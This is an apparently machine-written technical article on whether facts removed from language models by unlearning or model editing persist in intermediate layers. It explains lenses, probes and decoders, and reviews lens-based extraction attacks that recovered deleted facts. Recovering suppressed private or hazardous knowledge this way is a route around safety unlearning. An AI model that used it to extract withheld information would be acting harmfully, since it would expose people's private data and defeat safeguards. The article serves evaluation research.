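# Evidence from intermediate layers that unlearned facts persist in language models

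## What would it mean for an unlearned fact to persist inside a model?

Machine unlearning attempts to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen some of its training data. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the target may be one person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Retraining the model without that data would achieve this, but it is too expensive to do on request. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) notes that pretraining Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the paper's own unlearning procedure took about one. Researchers therefore adjust the finished model instead. A related field, called model editing or fact editing, adjusts finished models to change single facts, usually by replacing an old answer with a new one.

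The usual test in both fields is to ask the question again and see whether the old answer comes back. If it doesn't, the fact may be gone from the network, or it may still be there but blocked from reaching the output.

### From a prompt to an answer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the early model GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations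 in GPT*, write as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. Attention adds $a$, and the MLP adds $m$.

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything the layers pass to one another. The paper also notes that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, for instance by reading the information and writing its negative. Much of the later argument depends on this property.

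After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state of the final token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" gets a high score when the final hidden state points in the direction the matrix assigns to "Paris".

To complete the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model must predict the next token from the hidden state of the last word, "is", which starts out with no information about France. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) ran 225 such prompts through GPT-2 small and applied the model's output step at every layer to see which words the hidden state favoured. With the layers numbered 0 to 11, the country's name became noticeable at the last position in layer 9, where attention had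 copied it from the word "France". In layer 10, the capital scored higher than the country. They argue that a late MLP takes "France" as its input and adds a component that moves the hidden state towards "Paris", much as a function `get_capital(X)` would return a value for its argument.

Meng and colleagues instead hypothesize that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. The two accounts rest on different models and experiments, and both may well be partly right. A prompt that needs two facts shows more clearly how information moves between positions. *MicroLens* (2026) tracked "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6, reached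 the last token at layer 23, and was replaced by "Austin" at layer 26. Under either account, the answer forms over several layers and at more than one position before the model outputs anything, so researchers can look for it in places other than the output.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose that after some treatment the model no longer completes the prompt with "Paris". The layers may no longer add anything that points towards Paris. Or they may still add it, but a later layer cancels it or boosts other words above "Paris". The output looks the same in both cases. Maini, Feng and colleagues raise a version of this problem in *TOFU* (2024): if a model declines every question about a person, we can't tell from the refusals alone whether someone could still extract the information. Xu, Liu and colleagues ask in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) whether unlearning erases information or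 only suppresses it.

To make the question precise one needs a standard of comparison, because a model can be right about a fact that it never saw. Asked for the genre of an unknown novelist, it will give historical fiction some probability simply because many novelists write it. The standard is a model that really did go without the data, and this brings three models into play. The original model learned from everything. The unlearned model is the original after treatment. The retain model learned only from the retain set, that is, from the training data minus the forget set that the treatment is supposed to take away. Xu and colleagues state the goal as

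$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{M}, D_f) \approx \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{M}, D_r), \qquad D_r = D \setminus D_f$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearning procedure, $\mathcal{A}$ is ordinary training, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The two sides should be statistically indistinguishable.

A fact has been removed if the unlearned model encodes no more about it than the retain model does, and suppressed if the model still encodes it but no longer outputs it. A treatment can also fall between the two, weakening the encoding without erasing it. Some treatments appear to succeed only because they damage the model so badly that it produces gibberish on every topic, so researchers also check that performance on the retain set has not dropped.

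The definition of removal is hard to apply to facts from pretraining, such as the capital of France, because nobody has a retain model for them and making one would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Researchers get round this by teaching a model invented facts through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. They can then make a retain model with just one more short round. For real facts, they have to use stand-ins for the retain model, which makes a claim of full removal harder to support.

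### Methods

The editing methods change a few chosen weight matrices. ROME (introduced by Meng and colleagues) treats one MLP matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table from subjects to properties. It makes a rank-one change to the matrix, the simplest kind, to give one subject a new property while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes MEMIT, which spreads thousands of such changes over a range of MLP layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). Meng and colleagues designed both methods to write new facts. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) adapted them to delete facts.

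Most other methods fine-tune the model until the answer becomes improbable. Gradient ascent does this by reversing ordinary training, changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. This can also damage knowledge the model should keep. In an example from Eldan and Russinovich, Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is", and the model is penalised for predicting "Harry" as the next word. This does more to make the model lose the meaning of "my name is" than to make it forget the novels. The loss also has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it until the model breaks.

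NPO, short for negative preference optimization, addresses the breakdown. It borrows from a kind of training in which people mark one response as better than another, and keeps only the rejected response. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer to be forgotten and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

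Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference copy, normally the original model, gives to the answer, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the penalty is. Once the current model's probability $P_\theta$ is far below $P_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is close to zero and training does little to lower $P_\theta$ further. SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the reference copy and instead penalises the answer's average log-probability per token.

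"I don't know" training teaches the model a substitute answer without directly targeting the old one. Maini and colleagues pair each forget question with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and train on those pairs together with the retain set. Eldan and Russinovich use a more elaborate substitute. They estimate, word by word, what a model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would predict, and fine-tune the real model towards those generic predictions, so that it continues "Harry Potter studies" with something other than magic.

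*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) as steering hidden states towards random targets. RMU pushes the hidden states that forget-set text produces at a chosen middle layer towards a random vector, which leaves the later layers with little usable information.

### Test sets

Four benchmarks supply most of the facts.

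CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. One of their test edits is meant to change the model's answer to the prompt "Pierre Curie's area of work is" from physics to "medicine". A record typically adds two rephrasings of the prompt, to test whether the edit carries over, and ten prompts about similar subjects for whom the old answer should still hold.

TOFU contains 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in (historical fiction). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the authors, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20. Because the fine-tuning data is the only source of these facts, TOFU comes with a proper retain model, which makes it the natural benchmark for testing removal in the strict sense. The setup is somewhat artificial, however, because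 a model may not store a fact learned in five passes of fine-tuning the same way it stores one learned from years of web text.

MUSE uses real text from news articles and the Harry Potter books. Each item either gives the model the start of a passage to see whether it continues word for word, or asks a question about the passage's content. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that test background knowledge that could help someone planning harm. Its forget set covers an area of expertise, so unlearning succeeds if the model scores about as well as guessing on the dangerous topics and as well as before on everything else.

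### What depends on the difference

Suppression that held against every prompt might be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers and only lets people send prompts. Patil and colleagues give two reasons to remove the fact from the weights instead. First, nobody can list all future prompts, and no prompt can extract a fact that is absent from the weights. Second, many developers publish their weights. Anyone who has them can inspect the hidden states directly or fine-tune the model briefly to bring the knowledge back (called relearning), and output tests don't cover either method.

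It is less clear what the law requires. Rules such as the European Union's right to be forgotten may oblige a developer to remove a person's information from a model, but Patil and colleagues concede that "deleting" does not have the clear meaning for a language model that it has for a database. A regulator could in principle accept suppression. But if a developer claims that the information is gone, or that a published model lacks some hazardous knowledge, that claim is false if the model merely withholds the answer.

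It is reasonable to expect suppression from gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and "I don't know" training, because their losses are based on the model's output probabilities and don't reward changes in the middle layers. A small change near the output can be enough to meet these objectives, and Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this. The case is less obvious for ROME, MEMIT and RMU, which act on earlier layers, but editing a few matrices still leaves the weights of all the other layers unchanged.

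A drop in the answer's score near the output proves little by itself, because it also occurs in ordinary models. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer of such models weakens correct predictions, apparently as a guard against overconfidence, so researchers need to compare an unlearned model with the original. They can then test the hypothesis that, after unlearning, a lens or a probe can still decode the answer from the hidden states of the middle layers, and only the layers near the output prevent the model from producing it.

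## How do researchers read a fact from a middle layer?

The numbers in a hidden state are unlabeled, so researchers need a reading method to find out whether they encode an answer. The method takes in a hidden state and returns a word, a choice between options or a stretch of text. The main methods are three lenses, two kinds of probe and the trained decoder. They differ mostly in how much training they need and what they train on. An untrained method finds a fact only if the model stores it in the form the method expects. Training on known answers lets a method find more, but some of what it returns may then come from the training rather than the hidden state.

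### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020 and needs no training data. It applies the model's output step to an earlier layer. For the hidden state $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$, it computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(l)})$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the model's final normalisation. The final hidden state is $h^{(l)}$ plus everything the later layers add. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, the logit lens amounts to setting all those additions to zero.

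A toy model shows when this works. Its vocabulary has two words, its hidden states have three numbers, and we can ignore normalisation. The row of $W_U$ for "Spain" is (1, 0, 0), and the row for "France" is (0, 1, 0). The prompt is "Madrid is the capital of", and after a middle layer the hidden state at the last token is (2, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the two rows gives Spain a score of 2 and France a score of 0, so the probability of Spain is

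$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 88\%$$

Suppose unlearning changes a late layer so that it adds (−3, 2, 0) to this state. The state becomes (−1, 2, 0), the scores are −1 and 2, and the probability of Spain falls to $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{2})$, or about 5%. The model answers "France", but the logit lens at the middle layer still gives Spain a probability of 88%. This is the simplest form of suppression, and the lens detects it because the middle layer stores the answer along the same direction the model uses at the output.

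If the middle state is (0, 0, 2) instead, both words score 0 because both rows have a zero in the third place. The lens shows 50/50, as it would for a state of all zeros. But the third number might well carry the answer. Perhaps the model writes 2 there for Spanish cities and −2 for French ones, and a later layer turns that number into a score for the country. The first kind of reading error is therefore a false negative, in which a fixed lens misses information that the model stores in another basis, meaning along directions other than those it uses at the output.

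Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a precise condition for this kind of blind spot. They call a direction $v$ of length one $\varepsilon$-insensitive if

$$\inf_{\lambda}\,\lVert W_U v - \lambda \mathbf{1}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition means that moving the hidden state along $v$ changes every token's score by nearly the same amount. Softmax cancels any change that all the scores share, so the probabilities hardly move. The third axis of the toy model satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$, and so does the diagonal between the first two axes, which raises the scores of Spain and France equally. Under some assumptions about noise, they prove that the information about an answer that reaches the output along $v$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the amount in the hidden state has a lower bound that doesn't depend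 on $W_U$. A hidden state can therefore encode an answer that leaves no trace in the output, but the proof doesn't show that any particular unlearning method produces such a state.

There is some reason to expect the logit lens to work on real models, because layers only add to the residual stream, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. But this isn't guaranteed. Belrose and colleagues report that the readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer in GPT-2 but make no sense before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input word. The lens can also be biased where it does work, giving some tokens more probability than the final layer does, averaged over a lot of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia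 models they compared, which differ in size by a factor of about 75, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a translation step before the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. Belrose and colleagues train them on ordinary unlabelled text, preferably text the model's developers held back from pretraining. The training minimises the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. It runs for 250 steps, and training a full set of lenses for one model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

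The main assumption is that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can translate one layer's directions into those of the last layer. If a later layer in the toy model adds the third number to the first, a well-fitted lens would learn to do the same. It would turn (0, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 2) and give Spain a probability of 88%.

The lens is trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They erased individual directions from the hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and found that the directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

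A middle layer can give a better answer than the output even in a model that hasn't unlearned anything. Belrose and colleagues gave three models from the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families prompts that included examples with wrong answers. The models' own answers were most accurate when read from an early layer, and were no better than guessing by the last layer.

For an unlearned model, researchers have to decide which model to fit the lens on, because the two options test different things.

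Researchers can fit a lens on the original model and apply it to the unlearned one to test whether the hidden state still encodes the fact in the form the original model used to produce its answer. If the answer appears, the encoding has very probably survived. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because unlearning may have moved the fact to other directions that the lens doesn't cover.

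A lens fitted on the unlearned model adjusts to any such move, but it also learns to imitate a model that no longer gives the answer. It therefore tests whether that model's later layers would normally turn this hidden state into the answer. Suppose unlearning deletes the step in the toy model that adds the third number to the first. From (0, 0, 2), the lens fitted on the original model still gives Spain 88%, while the refitted lens gives 50% because it has no such step to imitate. The result also depends on the training text. Generic text will hardly ever mention the 20 invented authors that a TOFU model is supposed to forget, so a lens refitted on it could keep the general translation and still show their details. If the training text includes the forget set, the lens may learn the suppression too.

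Belrose and colleagues tested how well a lens fitted on one model works on a fine-tuned version of it. They fitted one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, then applied the LLaMA lens to Vicuna with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On web-style text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than the one fitted on Vicuna, and on chat dialogues there was no significant difference. This suggests that a lens fitted on the original model may still work after unlearning methods that resemble ordinary fine-tuning, such as NPO. It is weaker evidence for RMU, which is designed to change middle-layer hidden states.

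### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also translates the hidden state first, but it takes the translation from the model's own later layers and doesn't fit it to their output. It comes from work by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, give the formula as

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(T)}_{p'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{p}}\right], \qquad z = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l\, h^{(l)}_p)$$

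Here $p$ is the token position that the lens reads, $p'$ is the same position or a later one, and $T$ is a layer near the end. The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry measures how much one number in the later hidden state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The method averages this matrix over generic text and pairs of positions, so it needs unlabelled text but no training in the usual sense.

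The Jacobian lens relies on the assumption that one averaged linear map describes the later layers well enough for the fact in question. If a later layer of the toy model adds the third number to the first, the Jacobian includes that connection, and (0, 0, 2) again gives Spain 88%. Adding a constant doesn't change a derivative, so if the late layer adds (−3, 2, 0) to every state, the Jacobian lens still gives Spain 88% from the middle state (2, 0, 0). A tuned lens fitted on that model would include the constant in $b_l$ and give Spain 5%.

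Song and colleagues chose this lens because unlearning may change the geometry of the residual stream without removing the fact, which would make the logit lens unreliable. Their results stayed stable when they recomputed the lens on the unlearned models. They note that the original experiments validated the lens on general text, where nobody had trained the model to suppress anything.

### Linear probes

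A linear probe learns the directions to read from labelled examples. In the form that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use, it is

$$\hat{y} \sim \text{softmax}(A h^{(l)} + b)$$

with one row of $A$ for each possible answer. The formula resembles the logit lens, but the rows come from training on hidden states whose correct answers the researcher supplies, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. In the toy model, a probe trained on other cities could end up with (0, 0, 1) as its row for Spain and (0, 0, −1) as its row for France. The state (0, 0, 2) then scores 2 and −2, and the probe gives Spain 98%. It reads the answer that the logit lens missed.

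But the probe could get Madrid right from the same numbers even if the model had never learned where Madrid is. Suppose the third number only reflects whether a city's name looks Spanish. The model could still produce a 2 there for Madrid, and the probe would learn from the labels for Seville and Lyon that Spanish-looking names go with Spain. The link from spelling to country would come from the labels and might not exist in the model at all. This is the second kind of reading error, a false positive, in which a trained method learns the task from its labels instead of reading what the model has stored. Anyone who uses a linear probe assumes that the model encodes the answer along a straight direction and that the score doesn't come from this error.

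Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

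| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is barely more accurate on the real task and memorises far more, so most researchers who want to make claims about the model prefer small or linear probes. Comparisons between layers need the same caution. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Probe accuracy can therefore rise or fall across layers for reasons that have little to do with where the model stores the property.

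Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same formula. But it is an imperfect measure. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective method. The paper's explanation is that hidden states may themselves contain information that helps with random labels, so accuracy on a control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

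For facts, the usual control is to shuffle the answers. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tests whether hidden states encode geography, such as which countries share a border. It also retrains each probe on randomly shuffled answers and averages ten such runs, which shows how well a probe can do when the labels are meaningless. But I don't expect this control to catch the Madrid problem.

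A probe that relies on spelling passes the check because spelling is a real pattern that shuffling destroys along with everything else. A better comparison is with a retain model. If a probe trained in the same way on the retain model's hidden states also gets Madrid right, the probe's success on the unlearned model doesn't show whether the fact survived.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a more easily available comparison, between Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model and the original Llama-2 model. They trained linear probes on both models' hidden states using two-option trivia questions, and also compared the probes with the models' own answers. Comparing the two models can show whether unlearning changed what a probe can read, but without a retain model, it can't show how much a probe would read from a model that had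 never seen the books.

### Contrast-consistent probes

One way to keep the labels from teaching the probe is not to use any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turn each into a pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". They record the hidden state for each text and subtract the average of all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word. The probe then turns each state into a probability $p$ that the text is true, and training minimises

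$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives 50% to everything. The method needs questions but no answers, and it relies on the assumption that few features other than truth behave this way.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were correct 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their preference for one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, which is closer to the situation after unlearning, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't drop (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

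Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the assumption fails because the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. For any such property $g$, even one unrelated to truth, a probe that outputs $p(x^+) = g$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g$ makes both terms of the loss zero, since the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero. Which property the probe finds depends on what stands out in the hidden states.

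They then tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated the reviews by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the film, and the probe learned Alice's opinion. So a contrast-consistent probe avoids learning answers from labels, but when it fails on an unlearned model, the fact may still be there because the probe may have found a more prominent feature instead.

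### Trained decoders

Both kinds of probe choose between a few given answers. A trained decoder produces free text. Reisizadeh and colleagues give each layer of the unlearned model a new output matrix $W^{(l)}$, which starts as a copy of the model's own output weights, and train it on questions $q$ and answers $a$ from the forget set:

$$\min_{W^{(l)}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(l)}}\left(a_t \mid h^{(l)}(q, a_{<t})\right)\right]$$

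At each step the decoder predicts the next answer token $a_t$ from the hidden state that the model computes for the question and the answer so far. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss. The researchers train the decoder on 80% of the forget questions and test it on the other 20%. For TOFU, the 400 forget questions cover 20 authors and are split into 320 for training and 80 for testing.

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this is a stricter test than a linear probe on multiple-choice questions. A model can fail such questions just by misranking a few candidate tokens at one position, while its hidden states may still contain enough information to write out the answer.

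The decoder can also learn far more from its own training data than a tuned lens can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,000 numbers, it has 100 million weights, while the matrix of a tuned lens has 4 million. Belrose and colleagues avoided training a new output matrix partly because of its size, and found that it needed more training and often gave worse predictions. The test questions are new to the decoder, so it can't have memorised their answers word for word. But a random split of TOFU's questions puts the same authors in both parts, and an answer about an author's birthplace or best-known book may help with another question about that author. The method therefore assumes that the training answers don't reveal the test answers. Training an identical decoder on a retain model would check this, but Reisizadeh and colleagues describe no such control.

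### Scores and chance

Researchers must convert a reading method's output into a score. To interpret that score, they need to know what a model without the fact would get. In the table, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which is 50,000 in the examples.

| Score | What it measures | Result of blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k membership | Whether the answer is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens | $k/V$, or 0.02% for $k = 10$ |
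| Answer rank | The answer's place when tokens are in order of score, with 1 the best | About $V/2$ on average, or 25,000 |
| Answer probability | The share of probability that the answer gets after softmax | $1/V$, or 0.002% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | How often the correct option gets the highest score | 50% with two options, 25% with four |
| Entailment | How often the generated text implies the correct answer | No general formula |

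For the first three, blind guessing is far too low a standard, because even a retain model favours plausible answers. Searching in many places raises the success rate further. If a researcher checks three answer tokens at ten layers and five positions, and counts a success whenever one of them is in the top ten, even random rankings would succeed about 3% of the time, assuming the 150 checks are independent.

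Song and colleagues therefore measure chance with a retain model. They count a fact as accessible if any of its tokens enters the top ten at any of the layers and positions they examine, and include only questions where the unlearned model doesn't output the answer. With $A$ for the share of accessible facts, their score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain}}}$$

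The score is 0 if the answers are as accessible as in the retain model and 1 if they are as accessible as in the original model. The researchers chose which layers to search using a separate set of authors, which avoids picking layers that happen to score highest on the test.

Another problem with answer probabilities is that they depend on the lens. Because of the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, a logit-lens probability of 5% at layer 15 isn't comparable with 5% at the output. It is safer to compare the original, unlearned and retain models using the same lens at the same layer. Answers of several tokens complicate all three scores, because the researcher must decide whether to score the first token, any token or the whole sequence.

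The chance level is easiest to state for multiple-choice accuracy, provided that the correct answers are balanced. If "Yes" is correct 60% of the time, a probe that always answers "Yes" scores 60%. The contrast-consistent probe's loss doesn't determine which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues try both and keep the higher accuracy. This raises the score for guessing slightly above 50%, to about 52% on a test of 400 questions and 56% on one of 40.

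Entailment suits free text, where a correct answer may use different words from the reference. Reisizadeh and colleagues have a separate language model judge whether the generated answer implies the correct one. The chance level depends on how easy the answers are to guess and how lenient the judge is, so it can only be measured with a retain model. The upper end of the scale also has to be measured, since their original TOFU model scored just 26.7% even though it had been trained on the answers. For MUSE they use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference text, and for WMDP a language model grades each answer from 1 to 4. Neither score has a fixed chance level, since an answer can share words with the reference or earn partial credit without containing the fact.

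## Are facts deleted by model editing still readable in the middle layers?

Facts deleted by model editing can in many cases still be read in the middle layers. Patil and colleagues appear to have been the first to test this systematically. They used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts from the 28-layer model GPT-J, then searched its middle layers for the answers with the logit lens. When the deletion wasn't designed to hide the answer from the lens, they found it in 21% to 99% of cases, depending on the editing method, its training objective and the dataset. But they didn't measure how often the same search succeeds on a model that never knew the facts, so the lower figures are hard to interpret.

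### A budget of candidates

The search produces a list of candidate words, and Patil and colleagues count it as a success if the answer is anywhere on the list. They call the length of the list the budget, $B$. They justify this criterion with three situations in which a short list is enough to do harm. An attacker may be able to check each candidate, as when trying passwords. An attacker may also act on all of them at once, for instance by harassing a person through several possible email addresses. Finally, someone who asked a company to delete their work address would hardly be satisfied if a known method still produced it among a few candidates.

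One of their examples is the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", from which an edit deletes the answer "Spain". Their first attack, Head Projection, applies the logit lens at each layer in a chosen set $L$ and collects the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C = \bigcup_{l \in L} \text{top-}k\left(D^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $D^{(l)}$ is the lens's probability distribution at layer $l$. The budget is $B = k|L|$, so taking 4 tokens from each of 5 layers gives 20 candidates, or fewer if a token appears at more than one layer.

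The second attack, Probability Delta, looks for tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next:

$$C = \bigcup_{l \in L} \text{top-}k\left(D^{(l+1)} - D^{(l)}\right) \cup \text{bottom-}k\left(D^{(l+1)} - D^{(l)}\right)$$

Suppose "Spain" has a lens probability of 1% at layer 16, 20% at layer 17 and 2% at layer 18, while "the" stays at 30% throughout. "Spain" is included in the list because its probability rises and falls sharply, even though "the" is more probable at every layer. Selecting tokens by these changes is well suited to finding a deleted answer, because its probability has to drop somewhere before the output.

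The researchers tuned both attacks, including the choice of layers, on 100 facts outside the test set. For GPT-J, Head Projection worked best with 4 tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. Probability Delta worked best with the two largest rises at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23).

### How much the edits left behind

The test used 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of short question-answer pairs derived from Wikipedia. Each had a single-token answer that GPT-J gave correctly before the edit. ROME changed the MLP at layer 6, and MEMIT changed the MLPs at layers 5 to 7.

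An editing method determines which weights change, but it also needs an objective that defines what the change should achieve. Patil and colleagues compared several objectives. Empty Response trains the model to say something uninformative, which in most experiments was the word "dummy". Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the old answer. Error Injection raises the probability of a specific false answer. Nobody would want this in practice, but it is the standard test of an editing method.

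The table shows the percentage of deleted facts that Head Projection found with 20 candidates. The last two rows show defences, which also train the model against the lens.

| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Empty Response | 36.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 88.6 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 | 98.6 | 20.7 | 89.7 |
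| Head Projection defence | 4.4 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 53.5 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 1.7 | 34.2 | 2.9 | 39.9 |

For ROME with Empty Response on CounterFact, Probability Delta recovered 38% of the deleted facts, slightly more than Head Projection. It recovered 18% even with a single candidate answer, and allowing more than 20 helped little. The edits had worked by the usual standard, since the model now assigned nearly all the probability to "dummy".

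For ROME on CounterFact, the choice of objective greatly affects the results, and the objectives rank roughly as expected. Of the first three, only Fact Erasure refers to the old answer. The other two only require a different answer to rank highest at the output, so the old one can remain in the middle layers. Head Projection's success also rose from 37% to 55% when the replacement answer was "I don't know" instead of "dummy".

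However, the order is different for ROME on zsRE, where Error Injection left the fewest readable answers (21%). Patil and colleagues don't explain why this is so far below the 99% on CounterFact. Their appendix may also contain a clerical error, since four of the six figures for Error Injection by fine-tuning GPT-J are identical to those for ROME on Llama-2. This doesn't affect the table above, but it is a reason to be cautious about the Error Injection results until someone replicates them.

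MEMIT usually left more of the deleted facts readable than ROME did. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable, but also that MEMIT may simply have made weaker edits. In GPT-J, it achieved only 88% of the intended change at the output with Empty Response on CounterFact, against almost 100% for ROME. Their results for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, count against weaker edits as the explanation. Both methods achieved more than 99% of the intended change at the output with Empty Response, yet Head Projection found 87% of the answers in the middle layers after MEMIT and 28% after ROME.

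### The missing baseline

A list of 20 candidates can contain the right answer just because that answer is a plausible guess. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is one of ten common countries 40% of the time. A model that puts those ten countries on every list will succeed 40% of the time even if it stores none of the facts.

Neither the main text nor the appendix of the published version measures how often Head Projection would find the right answer by guessing. Patil and colleagues left out every fact that GPT-J didn't know, which was reasonable because there was nothing to delete. But running Head Projection on those facts would have provided a rough baseline, and there were plenty of them, since GPT-J answered only 34% of the single-token CounterFact prompts correctly. The comparison would have been imperfect because unknown facts probably have rarer answers and the model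 may half-know some of them.

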